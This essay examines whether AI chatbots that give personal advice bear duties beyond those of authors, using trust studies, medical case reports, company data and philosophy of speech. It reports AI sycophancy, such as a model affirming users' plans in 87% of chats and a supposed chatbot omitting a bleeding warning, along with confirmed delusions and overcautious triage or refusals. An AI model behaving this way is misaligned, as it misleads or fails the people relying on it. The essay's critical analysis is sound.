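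Legal advice produced a similar pattern. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave 100 people in Britain short answers to questions about traffic, planning and property law, half from lawyers and half from ChatGPT. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Those who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT's answers 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Participants in a second experiment, with 78 people, also favoured ChatGPT. Those in the first experiment who knew the source rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. In a third experiment, people could tell the lawyers' answers from ChatGPT's only slightly better than chance.

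Schneiders and colleagues did not check which answers were correct, so they can't say whether preferring ChatGPT was a mistake, but one of their examples shows how it could be. A man's father got a ticket under what the man called section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer presumed that the ticket was issued under section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns something else. Someone who doesn't know the law has no obvious reason to prefer the lawyer's answer, and ChatGPT's seems to fit the question better.

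### A record of being right or wrong

People usually consult the same chatbot many times, so they might learn when to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the third experiment, the participants were students and the adviser was GPT-4.5. The AI argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions or in none of them. In the fifth discussion, it always argued against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident in. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each discussion.

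| | Persuaded by an AI that had been right four times | Persuaded by an AI that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. Without feedback, it made little difference whether the AI's record was perfect or hopeless. With feedback, people became much warier of an AI that had misled them, but an AI that had been right before could mislead them more easily. A user who has found a chatbot reliable on recipes and spreadsheets may also trust it on drug interactions, though the experiment did not test whether trust carries over from one subject to another.

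In the early discussions without feedback, the AI persuaded people more often when it argued for a true answer (81% of the time) than for a false one (48%). Hints with no explanation persuaded few people, and true hints worked no better than false ones. Discussion therefore seems to have helped people recognise the truth on questions where they already had a firm view. This advantage disappeared on questions they felt unsure about, which Jones and colleagues used for the last discussion in the first two experiments.

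The fourth experiment is relevant to Tone's comparison between a chatbot and a stranger. The AI adviser was GPT-5, and the human advisers were other participants whom the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of discussions and with the human strangers in 65%. In first discussions where the adviser disagreed with them, the figures were 83% and 50%. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI correctly identified it afterwards. The human advisers had no special knowledge, so a real expert might have been more persuasive.

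### Discounting advice from a machine

Defenders of the parity argument can point out that many people rate advice lower once they know a machine gave it. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, also occurs. Schneiders and colleagues cite a study of 1,183 people who preferred a human doctor to a doctor assisted by AI, and preferred both to an AI alone. They also cite experiments in which people followed numerical estimates and forecasts more closely when they believed an algorithm had produced them.

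Labels affect how much people say they trust a text. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested comments with and without logical fallacies, and participants rated their trust at 3.69 on average for comments with a human label and 2.88 for comments with an AI label. Unlabelled comments scored 2.71, so the human label increased trust, but the AI label did not clearly reduce it.

Good writing may outweigh the small loss of trust that comes from labelling a text as AI-generated. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied both the real source of health information and the source given on its label. Information scored 3.80 for trust with a human label and 3.67 with an AI label. But when the labels were accurate, AI text scored 3.78, slightly above the 3.67 for human text.

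The best recent evidence against a general preference for AI advice is a study of personal finance. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 Americans advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendations the same. Participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice, though the differences were modest. They also rated the planner's style higher on eight measures when the advice carried no label. Telling participants the true source made little difference, but they found AI-style advice better and more relevant when it was labeled as a planner's.

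This shows that sounding like an AI can be a disadvantage. The finding is of limited help to AI companies, because the researchers wrote the AI style to be neutral and analytical, and a chatbot can imitate a financial planner if a user or developer asks it to. No participants in these experiments were told that the same advice came from a book, which would be the most direct test of the parity argument.

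### What disclaimers do

A company can try to lower a chatbot's perceived authority by warning users. In August 2024, ChatGPT displayed the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Warnings inside answers have become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted how often the answers included a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. The rate fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model they tested to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Across all years, it was 2.5% for questions about medication safety and drug interactions, such as taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner.

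That count left out advice to see a doctor, which remains very common. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Only 11% contained a disclaimer about the model's qualifications, but 85% recommended consulting a professional, rising to 95% for questions written as if by patients or their families. An AI grader counted these recommendations somewhat more generously than human coders did. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 models did so in fewer than 2%.

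Such referrals may become less frequent as a conversation goes on. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on legal problems based on 65 court cases, in three-turn conversations. The models referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid in 81% of replies, but the median model's rate fell by 12.6 percentage points between the first reply and the second. The man with the sore knee asks about ibuprofen three messages after mentioning his blood thinner. If medical conversations follow the same pattern, he is less likely to be referred to a pharmacist than if he had asked right away.

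Before the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. Many still gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of. Since everyone read the warning, we can't tell how much it reduced this.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a more direct test in which 400 people worked on logic problems and numerical estimates. A permanent disclaimer and two other interventions each made people rely less on bad advice in at least some versions of the task. But the interventions generally did not help people choose when to rely on the AI, and some participants became more confident after choosing badly. One possible reason, according to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), is that the same standard wording appears beside many different kinds of answers.

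Wording specific to the answer works better. When Steyvers and colleagues had models begin with a phrase such as "I am not sure", people's confidence fell. Matching the phrase to the model's confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones but did not make their own answers more accurate.

Even this might not protect the man on warfarin. "Most adults can use ibuprofen" is true, so a model could state it with complete and justified confidence. He needs to know that his blood thinner makes him an exception, and he would not learn that from a general notice or an expression of uncertainty.

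### When readers can judge for themselves

Tone defends premise 3, about the reader's own judgment, by arguing that readers can weigh an idea and reject it. The experiments support his argument when people already know something about the subject or soon learn whether the advice was right. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's instructions for fixing a leaky tap finds out within minutes whether they worked.

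The man with the sore knee asks because he doesn't know the answer, and a bleed may be his only sign that the advice was wrong. A reader of a health book is in much the same position, and the mushroom hunters learned of their mistake only after eating. The evidence casts doubt on Tone's confidence in readers generally, but it doesn't show that they judge a chatbot's advice less well than a book's. A defender could fairly reply that the law has always protected publishers even though readers make mistakes.

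Chatbot users have less reason to check an answer than readers have to check a book, because the answer seems to take account of what they have said. If the chatbot has often been right, they may sensibly decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Under Section 311 of the Restatement, which covers false information that leads to physical injury, liability depends partly on whether the person's reliance was reasonable. As chatbots become more accurate, they will injure fewer people, but those they do injure will find it easier to show that they relied on the advice reasonably.

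Companies also encourage this reliance. Escher and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 principles instructed its models to suggest asking a lawyer instead of appearing to give specific legal advice. The 2026 version describes the model as potentially "like a brilliant friend who also has the knowledge of a doctor". Haupt's concern about misplaced trust applies here, because a user who accepts that description is not owed the duties a doctor would owe him. A company that describes its chatbot this way can still argue that adults are free to take risks with what they read, but its argument that the man should have known not to rely on the answer is weaker.

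## Whether people who take AI advice end up better or worse off

Persuading someone to follow advice harms them only if the advice is bad. Suppose the man with the sore knee reads the chatbot's sentence about ibuprofen, takes the tablets and bleeds. Whether the chatbot left him worse off depends on what he would have done without it. It probably made things worse if he would have read the warning about blood thinners on the packet, but not if he would have asked a friend who said ibuprofen was fine, or taken the tablets without asking anyone.

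The right comparison depends on the question. To test premise 2, researchers would give some people a chatbot and others a book or leaflet. A legislature deciding whether to restrict chatbots needs to compare them with what people would use instead, which may be a doctor, a search engine or nothing. In a negligence case, a court usually compares what happened with what would have happened if the company had taken reasonable care. The man could therefore win even if most people are better off with chatbots than without them.

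Evidence on any of these comparisons is scarce. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, surveys and experiments on self-triage (deciding how urgently one needs care) mostly record what people intend to do rather than what they actually do.

### A trial of advice on health, careers and relationships

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o and followed up with them afterwards. The researchers were mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

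Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem with the AI said they had followed its advice. In the control group, which had talked about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed it.

Some versions of GPT-4o received personal information about users, including their answers to questions about the problem they wanted to discuss. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase is small, but this experiment, unlike most of the tailoring experiments, gave the AI some of the relevant facts and later asked people what they had done.

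Following the advice did not make people measurably happier than talking about hobbies did. People who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being right after the conversation, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. In each group, about 6% to 8% had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so those who followed it may have been more motivated to change something.

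According to the article's title, AI advice "does not improve their well-being", but the trial shows only that it improved well-being no more than another chat with an AI did. No group read a leaflet, saw a counsellor or did nothing, so both kinds of conversation could have helped, or neither. Well-being is also a crude measure of advice, because someone can learn how to ask for a pay rise without feeling better two weeks later.

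The trial provides even less evidence about dangerous advice, because a second AI system blocked replies that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants, or 0.96%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

### What patients leave out

A model may be able to diagnose an illness from a complete description but be of little use to someone who describes it badly. In a study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public worked through medical scenarios using either a chatbot or their usual sources. The chatbot users did no better than the others. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy in this study fell from about 95% when the AI worked directly from the written cases to about 35% when members of the public used it, and attributes the drop largely to people leaving out or misdescribing information.

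That result partly supports the parity argument, since the chatbot left people no better informed than a web search might have. But unlike a book, a chatbot can ask for missing information. In a Google study that ran from June 2025 to April 2026, Breda and colleagues tested how much asking helps. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people described real symptoms to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. Users led the conversation in one group, as they do with most chatbots, while the AI asked follow-up questions in the other four.

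The researchers counted a response as accurate if the AI's five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a health professional. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average when the AI asked questions. It was 78% with the standard questions doctors learn in training and 72% when the AI chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's suggestions were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone.

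Only 1,228 participants reported a professional's diagnosis. Someone the AI wrongly reassured might never have seen a doctor, and would then be missing from the results. The study also measured diagnoses, not recoveries. It is still good evidence that a company can improve advice by making its chatbot ask questions, such as what other medicines someone takes.

### A human adviser, a search engine or no AI

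In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice.

People found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It was also more sycophantic, affirming what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the AI reduced donations by several pounds.

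The AI's advice in conversation differed from its answers to isolated questions. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. When it suggested an amount to a participant, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the user's perspective. A company that tests its model only with isolated questions may therefore learn little about the advice its users get.

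Two studies compared AI with sources closer to published advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI answers to questions about well-being above the most popular human answers on Reddit. Nobody followed the advice, so the ranking is evidence of its quality but not of its effects. Conversation may persuade people more than a short text does, but *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, found that it taught people only as much about politics as searching the internet did.

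Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became about 0.1 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended. There was no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

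Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than for company. Some of those who gave it up for two weeks wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. So even good advice from a chatbot may leave people slightly worse off socially, because it replaces a conversation with someone else. A book or a search engine can do the same, and the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot does it more. The experiment also covered every use of AI, not only advice, and the participants knew what they were giving up, which may have influenced their answers.

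### A poisoning case and psychiatric records

Trials with a few thousand participants can easily miss rare injuries, which tend to appear first in case reports. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced salt with sodium bromide for three months. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He hallucinated and spent three weeks in hospital, but recovered.

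His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The man had studied nutrition, distilled his own water and kept to a very restrictive diet, so he might have tried a risky experiment anyway. But he had looked for published advice on avoiding chloride and found only advice on avoiding sodium, which makes it more likely that the idea of using bromide came from ChatGPT.

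The man recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, and his doctors think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. If so, the statement was true, like "Most adults can use ibuprofen", and a chemistry book could print it. A reader of the book would have been more likely to see from the surrounding pages that it was not about food. Before OpenAI launched its health features, Live Science asked the company about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. A spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

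Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search for mentions of chatbots in the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. Staff had mentioned them in the notes of 126 patients, according to PsyPost, and chatbot use seemed to have made 38 of these patients worse. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. Other patients had used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms.

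These figures don't give a rate of harm among patients who use chatbots. Staff probably missed many cases because they didn't ask, and they had more reason to record a worrying chatbot conversation than one that went well. Someone who is becoming delusional may also spend more time talking to a chatbot, so the illness could explain the chatbot use. The Danish researchers accept that they have not documented direct causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of AI, reaches the same conclusion about reports of "AI-associated psychosis" in general.

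### What companies find in their users' conversations

AI companies have far more data than hospitals do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI.

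In the most serious category for beliefs, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder problems were more common, especially on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and 5% of those about health, had at least a moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

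A smaller number of conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. For example, some users had acted on false beliefs, and others regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them. Such signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or similar actions appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may not go back and tell the chatbot. But classifier errors could make the estimates too high or too low. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

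The study has no comparison group, so some of these users might have found the same encouragement in a book or an online forum. The researchers also saw only single conversations, not what happened afterwards. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, which is evidence against relying on users to notice the problem.

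OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still held for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, 1.8 million people would have such conversations each week. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, including some of the same people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

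Such figures can include people who were already suicidal when they turned to ChatGPT for help, so the figures would be well above zero even if every reply were good. People often misread them as a count of those whom ChatGPT has harmed. To learn whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it.

The figures tell us more about premise 4, on what the provider knows. OpenAI tries to recognise suicidal users automatically, although Volokh doubts this can work, and it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. It estimates that changes to its model reduced inadequate replies to such users by 65%. The clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a court would often find it hard to say what a careful reply should have been.

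### What people lose when a chatbot holds back

A company could avoid some of these harms by blocking whole subjects, as Tone fears. The harm from refusing is harder to see because case reports don't cover advice that a chatbot didn't give. If the chatbot refuses to discuss ibuprofen, the man with the sore knee may take the tablets without learning about the risk.

There is some evidence of what people would lose without AI advice. Research described in MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* found that people who followed AI advice would come closer to saving, spending and investing as standard economic models recommend. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes simulations in which most users over 30 built up meaningful savings by following such advice, whereas about 40% of the real people who wrote the questions put to the AI had less than $10,000.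 This gap overstates the benefit, since simulated users do what the AI recommends and real people may have no money to spare. Evaluations of chatbots designed for mental health, such as Woebot and Wysa, suggest that they may reduce depression and anxiety, though *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* describes the evidence as preliminary.

Excessive caution can also leave people worse off. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended overly urgent care in 64.8% of written cases that people could have managed at home. Real patients given that advice might pay for an unnecessary appointment or take one that someone else needed. But the same system underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies, so making it more cautious across the board would catch more emergencies but also send more people to care they don't need.

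Those error rates may be higher than in ordinary use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five models chose the right level of care 70.1% of the time in a natural format and 63.6% of the time in a more constrained one. In one example of the constrained format, the model had to answer with a single letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

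### A rare harm and a small benefit among a billion users

An adviser with a billion users can injure many people while helping far more. The table shows how this could happen if each user had one conversation like those in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. Two of the numbers come from the trial, and the rest are invented for illustration.

| Step | Assumption | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
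| People who receive a potentially harmful reply | 0.96% of users | The trial, without its filter | 9.6 million |
| People who follow it | 75% of those | The trial's rate for all advice | 7.2 million |
| People it seriously injures who would otherwise have been fine | 1 in 100 of those | Invented | 72,000 |
| Healthy days lost | 365 for each injured person | Invented | 26 million |
| Healthy days gained from good advice | 1 day for 1 in 10 users | Invented | 100 million |

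Compared with no advice, users gain 74 million healthy days overall. But if a search engine would have given them 90% of the chatbot's benefit with half as many injuries, they lose about 3 million healthy days by using the chatbot instead. The chatbot adds 10 million days of benefit over the search engine but takes away 13 million through additional injuries. A chatbot can therefore leave users worse off than published advice would, even if it is better for them than no advice.

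The result also depends heavily on how dangerous harmful replies are. If a typical one were only as risky as taking ibuprofen for ten days while on a blood thinner, which causes roughly one extra bleed per 1,300 courses, harmful replies would injure about 5,500 people instead of 72,000. If the typical risk of serious injury were four in a hundred, the losses would outweigh the gains even compared with no advice.

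Existing trials can't show which of these assumptions is closest to the truth. At a rate of 72,000 injuries per billion users, a trial of 2,302 people would most likely include no injuries. It would probably also fail to detect a benefit as small as one good day for one person in ten.

An overall gain doesn't help the 72,000 people who are injured, and it doesn't show that their injuries were unavoidable. If the company could halve harmful replies by testing its model on cases like the man's, without refusing more questions, it would prevent 36,000 injuries and everyone else would keep the benefit.

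## Whether the moral duties of an adviser differ from those of an author

Suppose two men with sore knees both take a blood thinner. One reads "Most adults can use ibuprofen" in a health book. The other tells a chatbot about his medication, asks whether he can take ibuprofen, and gets the same sentence in reply. Neither source adds a warning, and both men take ibuprofen and bleed as a result.

The author may deserve some blame. She could have guessed that some readers take blood thinners, and one more line would have helped them. But if the second man has a complaint that the first man lacks, it must come from how the words reached him, because the words and the injury are the same in both cases.

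### Why the listener's own decision might settle the matter

T. M. Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) gives a philosophical reason for treating the two cases alike. Under his "Millian Principle", a legal restriction on speech cannot be justified, even partly, by the false beliefs the speech causes or by the harm people do because it led them to think an action was worth taking. Scanlon argued that autonomous people regard themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and how to weigh reasons, so they could not accept a state's authority to protect them from false beliefs.

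Both men formed a belief and acted on it, so the principle would protect the author and the AI company equally. The principle is the philosophical basis for premise 3, about the reader's own judgment.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Scanlon's view is that a state may punish people for speech that gives orders, threatens, offers rewards or supplies the means to do something, but not for speech that persuades or enlightens. The notes include the question of whether someone who advises a bank robber is less responsible than the getaway driver. An adviser who knows the plan is probably no less responsible, and Tone makes an exception for this kind of help. The ibuprofen reply is protected on Scanlon's view, because the man already had the tablets and the chatbot only gave him a reason to think they were safe.

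But the principle protects too much speech. A doctor who says the same sentence to a patient she knows is on warfarin also injures him only through his own belief and decision. If that rules out damages against the author, it seems to rule out damages against the doctor too. The principle also concerns only what the law may restrict. A friend who gives careless medical advice over dinner can be morally at fault even if no court should hear the case.

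Scanlon later abandoned the principle in this form. In a 1979 essay, *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression*, he stopped using autonomy to exclude whole classes of reasons for restricting speech, and instead weighed people's interests as speakers, audiences and bystanders. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, he still prefers theories based on autonomy to those based on democracy, but writes that he came to believe his own was "mistaken in important respects". On his later approach, the man with the sore knee has two interests that may conflict. He wants chatbots to be free to answer questions about drugs, and he wants answers that reflect what he has told them.

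The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offer a different defence of parity in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argue that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the chain of causation. In one of their examples, someone drops a lit cigarette in the undergrowth, and as the flames are dying out, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré conclude that the second person caused the forest fire. Yania's jump into the trench fits this pattern fairly well, since he could see the water.

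The man with the sore knee chose freely and deliberately to take the tablets, but he didn't know that they were risky with his blood thinner. His choice was therefore not fully informed, so it didn't break the causal chain. The same is true of the man who read the book. Hart and Honoré's test doesn't excuse the AI company, but it also gives no reason to treat the company more harshly than the author.

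The packet's warning about blood thinners complicates this. If the book's reader sees the warning and takes the tablets anyway, he has made an informed choice. The chatbot's user may see the same warning and decide it can't apply to him, since he mentioned his blood thinner and still got what sounded like a yes. He knows the general risk but is mistaken about his own case because he trusts the reply.

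### Advice as an invitation to trust

Advice sometimes just gives people useful information or reminds them of reasons they already have. Edward Hinchman's *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005) describes a more demanding kind, in which the adviser asks someone to take her word about what he should do. If his trust in her is reasonable, it can itself give him a reason to act. Hinchman's *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* (2012) contrasts trusting a speaker with relying on words one merely overhears. When we trust someone who tells us something, we also rely on her attitude toward our reliance on her.

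Advisers arguably have stricter duties than authors. An adviser who invites someone to trust her about what he should do is asking him to act without checking everything for himself, and it is wrong to ask that of someone without considering his interests. Because she is inviting a particular person, she has to consider his case. Authors normally don't address a particular person, so they need only consider readers in general.

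The man asked whether he could take ibuprofen, so he naturally took the reply as a judgment about him. If his wife, who also takes a blood thinner, reads the reply and takes a tablet too, she may be hurt just as badly, but nobody invited her to trust it as advice about her own health. The man who read the book is in much the same position.

One objection is that a chatbot can't invite anyone's trust. Hinchman's adviser speaks out of care for the person she is advising, and a chatbot may have no care or intentions. Hinchman also excludes cases in which someone only passes on another person's word, because she isn't inviting trust in her own judgment. A chatbot that restates what medical websites have published might only be passing on their word. On this view, the man relied on the chatbot as he might rely on a clock, without trusting it in Hinchman's sense.

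But the company can invite users' trust, for example by encouraging them to connect their medical records. No employee considered this man's interests, but that hardly excuses the company if it invited his trust without making sure that its system would take his circumstances into account.

Whether the man was reasonable to accept the invitation is a separate question. Hinchman thinks people may trust advice without first investigating the adviser if there is evidence that her motives aren't purely selfish and no sign of untrustworthiness that they ought to have noticed. One such sign is advice from a near stranger that presumes intimate knowledge of your daily life. A statement in a book about which medication its reader takes would be an obvious sign of untrustworthiness, but the same statement from a chatbot might not be, because the user has supplied the information himself.

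Hinchman also describes an eccentric who sat on a park bench under a sign saying "Free Advice", and he counts excessive willingness to advise as a reason for distrust. This could be a problem for the case of the man who asked the chatbot about a drug, since a chatbot will advise almost anyone about almost anything. But the man's question was an ordinary one about a common drug, and the company may have encouraged him to ask it.

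Other accounts of advising do not depend on trust. Habgood-Coote's *Thinking Together* (2024) starts from the idea that people deciding what to do need to pool their resources. The man contributed the fact about his blood thinner, and the chatbot could have contributed the pharmacology. On this account, the failure was simply that the chatbot did not put the two together.

### Knowing that the listener is an exception

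A pharmacist who knows that a customer takes warfarin would be at fault if she answered his question with only "Most adults can use ibuprofen", but a passer-by who knew nothing about him would not be at fault for giving the same answer.

The argument for this judgment is that speakers should avoid misleading people in ways they can foresee. The philosopher Paul Grice called what a remark suggests beyond its literal meaning an "implicature," and here the implicature is "so you can." A speaker who knows the listener is an exception can foresee the mistake, so she is careless if she does nothing to prevent it.

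Recognising the danger requires knowing both that the man takes a blood thinner and that ibuprofen is risky with one. The man knew better than anyone what he was taking, but he didn't know about the risk. An author knows about the risk and can print a warning for readers to apply to themselves, but she doesn't know what this man takes. The chatbot had his medication in its input, and a model trained on large amounts of medical text could almost certainly have identified the risk. So the company's system, unlike the man or the author, had all the information it needed to recognise the danger.

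A more serious objection to this argument is that if a duty depends on knowing about someone, a company could avoid it by giving its chatbot no memory. To some extent that is acceptable, since a person using a chatbot that clearly remembers nothing has much the same reason to check its advice as a reader has to check a book's. But a doctor can't escape blame by never asking what medicines her patients take, because asking is part of her job. We can't determine whether asking is also part of a chatbot's job from an argument about knowledge alone.

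A company can wrong people by giving them the impression that its advice is tailored, even when it isn't. Suppose a chatbot asks about the user's age, illnesses and medicines, then discards the answers and sends everyone the same sentence from the health book. This is published advice in the strict sense, because the text is fixed in advance and identical for all. Yet the company has treated its users worse than the book's author treated her readers, because the questions lead each user to think that the reply takes account of his answers.

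Suppose a woman who takes no other medicines uses this chatbot, and the ibuprofen does her no harm. The company may still have wronged her. Hinchman argues in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that one person can betray another's trust while doing exactly what the other trusted them to do, for example if they do it only because somebody forced them. The woman trusted the company to use her answers and got suitable advice by luck. By contrast, if a chatbot took account of everything doctors know about a drug but was wrong because nobody had discovered a particular interaction, it would disappoint the user's trust without betraying it.

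The company in the ibuprofen case did not intend to discard what users say, so its fault is carelessness, not deception. If its own tests had shown that the model often ignores the medicines users mention, and it had kept promoting the chatbot for health questions without telling anyone, its carelessness would be harder to distinguish from deception.

### Influence that bypasses judgment

Scanlon's original defence of speech assumes that listeners use their own judgment before acting on what they hear. Some kinds of influence interfere with that judgment. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, and distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion. In the paper's example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she explains that shoppers stay out later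 in summer, or offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she leaves them no acceptable alternative. She deceives them, and so manipulates them, if she threatens to fire them without having the authority to do it.

Someone can also manipulate you with true statements, and the result may even be good for you. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who know that you worry about your weight and want you to drink less. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, without telling you why. You decide not to drink and agree that this is the better decision, but your friends have secretly steered you towards it.

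The argument for a difference is that a speaker who covertly influences someone's decision can't escape responsibility by saying that the listener decided for himself. Private facts about a person make it easier to find and exploit his weaknesses. Advisers often have such facts and authors usually don't, so advisers need more restraint.

On Susser and colleagues' account, the basic ibuprofen case is not manipulation, because nobody was trying to hide anything. Suppose instead that a sycophantic chatbot leaves out the bleeding warning because the man sounds hopeful. The influence is then hidden, exploits his wish to be told yes, and is tailored to him. They look for all three characteristics in a manipulative practice but consider only hiddenness essential.

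Intention is still a problem, because the company wanted satisfied customers and may never have meant to conceal the risk. Susser and colleagues describe manipulative practices as strategies "that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation", which avoids having to prove an effect on each user. But they still think that manipulation requires someone who means the influence to be hidden. A company that discovered the pattern and kept it because users rated the answers highly would come close to meeting that requirement.

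Their account of what makes an influence hidden helps the man more. Nobody can track everything that affects their choices, so people depend on assumptions that are usually reliable. Smokers, for example, understand roughly why there are gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put the pictures there, they would rightly feel manipulated. Similarly, someone who has just answered a chatbot's questions about medicines assumes that the reply will use the answers. A company that asks the questions only to make a fixed reply more convincing exploits that assumption.

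Authors can manipulate people too. Susser and colleagues say that targeting makes manipulation more worrying but isn't necessary for it, so a dishonest diet book can be manipulative even though every reader gets the same text. The difference between advisers and authors is therefore one of degree, but it can be large because a private conversation has no other readers who could expose the manipulation.

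This argument doesn't cover honest mistakes. Some philosophers would define manipulation as careless influence, hidden or not, and the ibuprofen reply might then count as manipulation. The sentence in the book might too, if its author was careless about exceptions, so the broader definition does little to distinguish the two cases.

### Depending on someone who is able to help

The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have obligations to many others to whom they have made no promise or commitment. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on the blog Ethics of Global Responsibility, explains that Goodin bases all special responsibilities on vulnerability. In his view, a person has a special responsibility to protect others to the extent that they depend on that person or are vulnerable to that person's choices.

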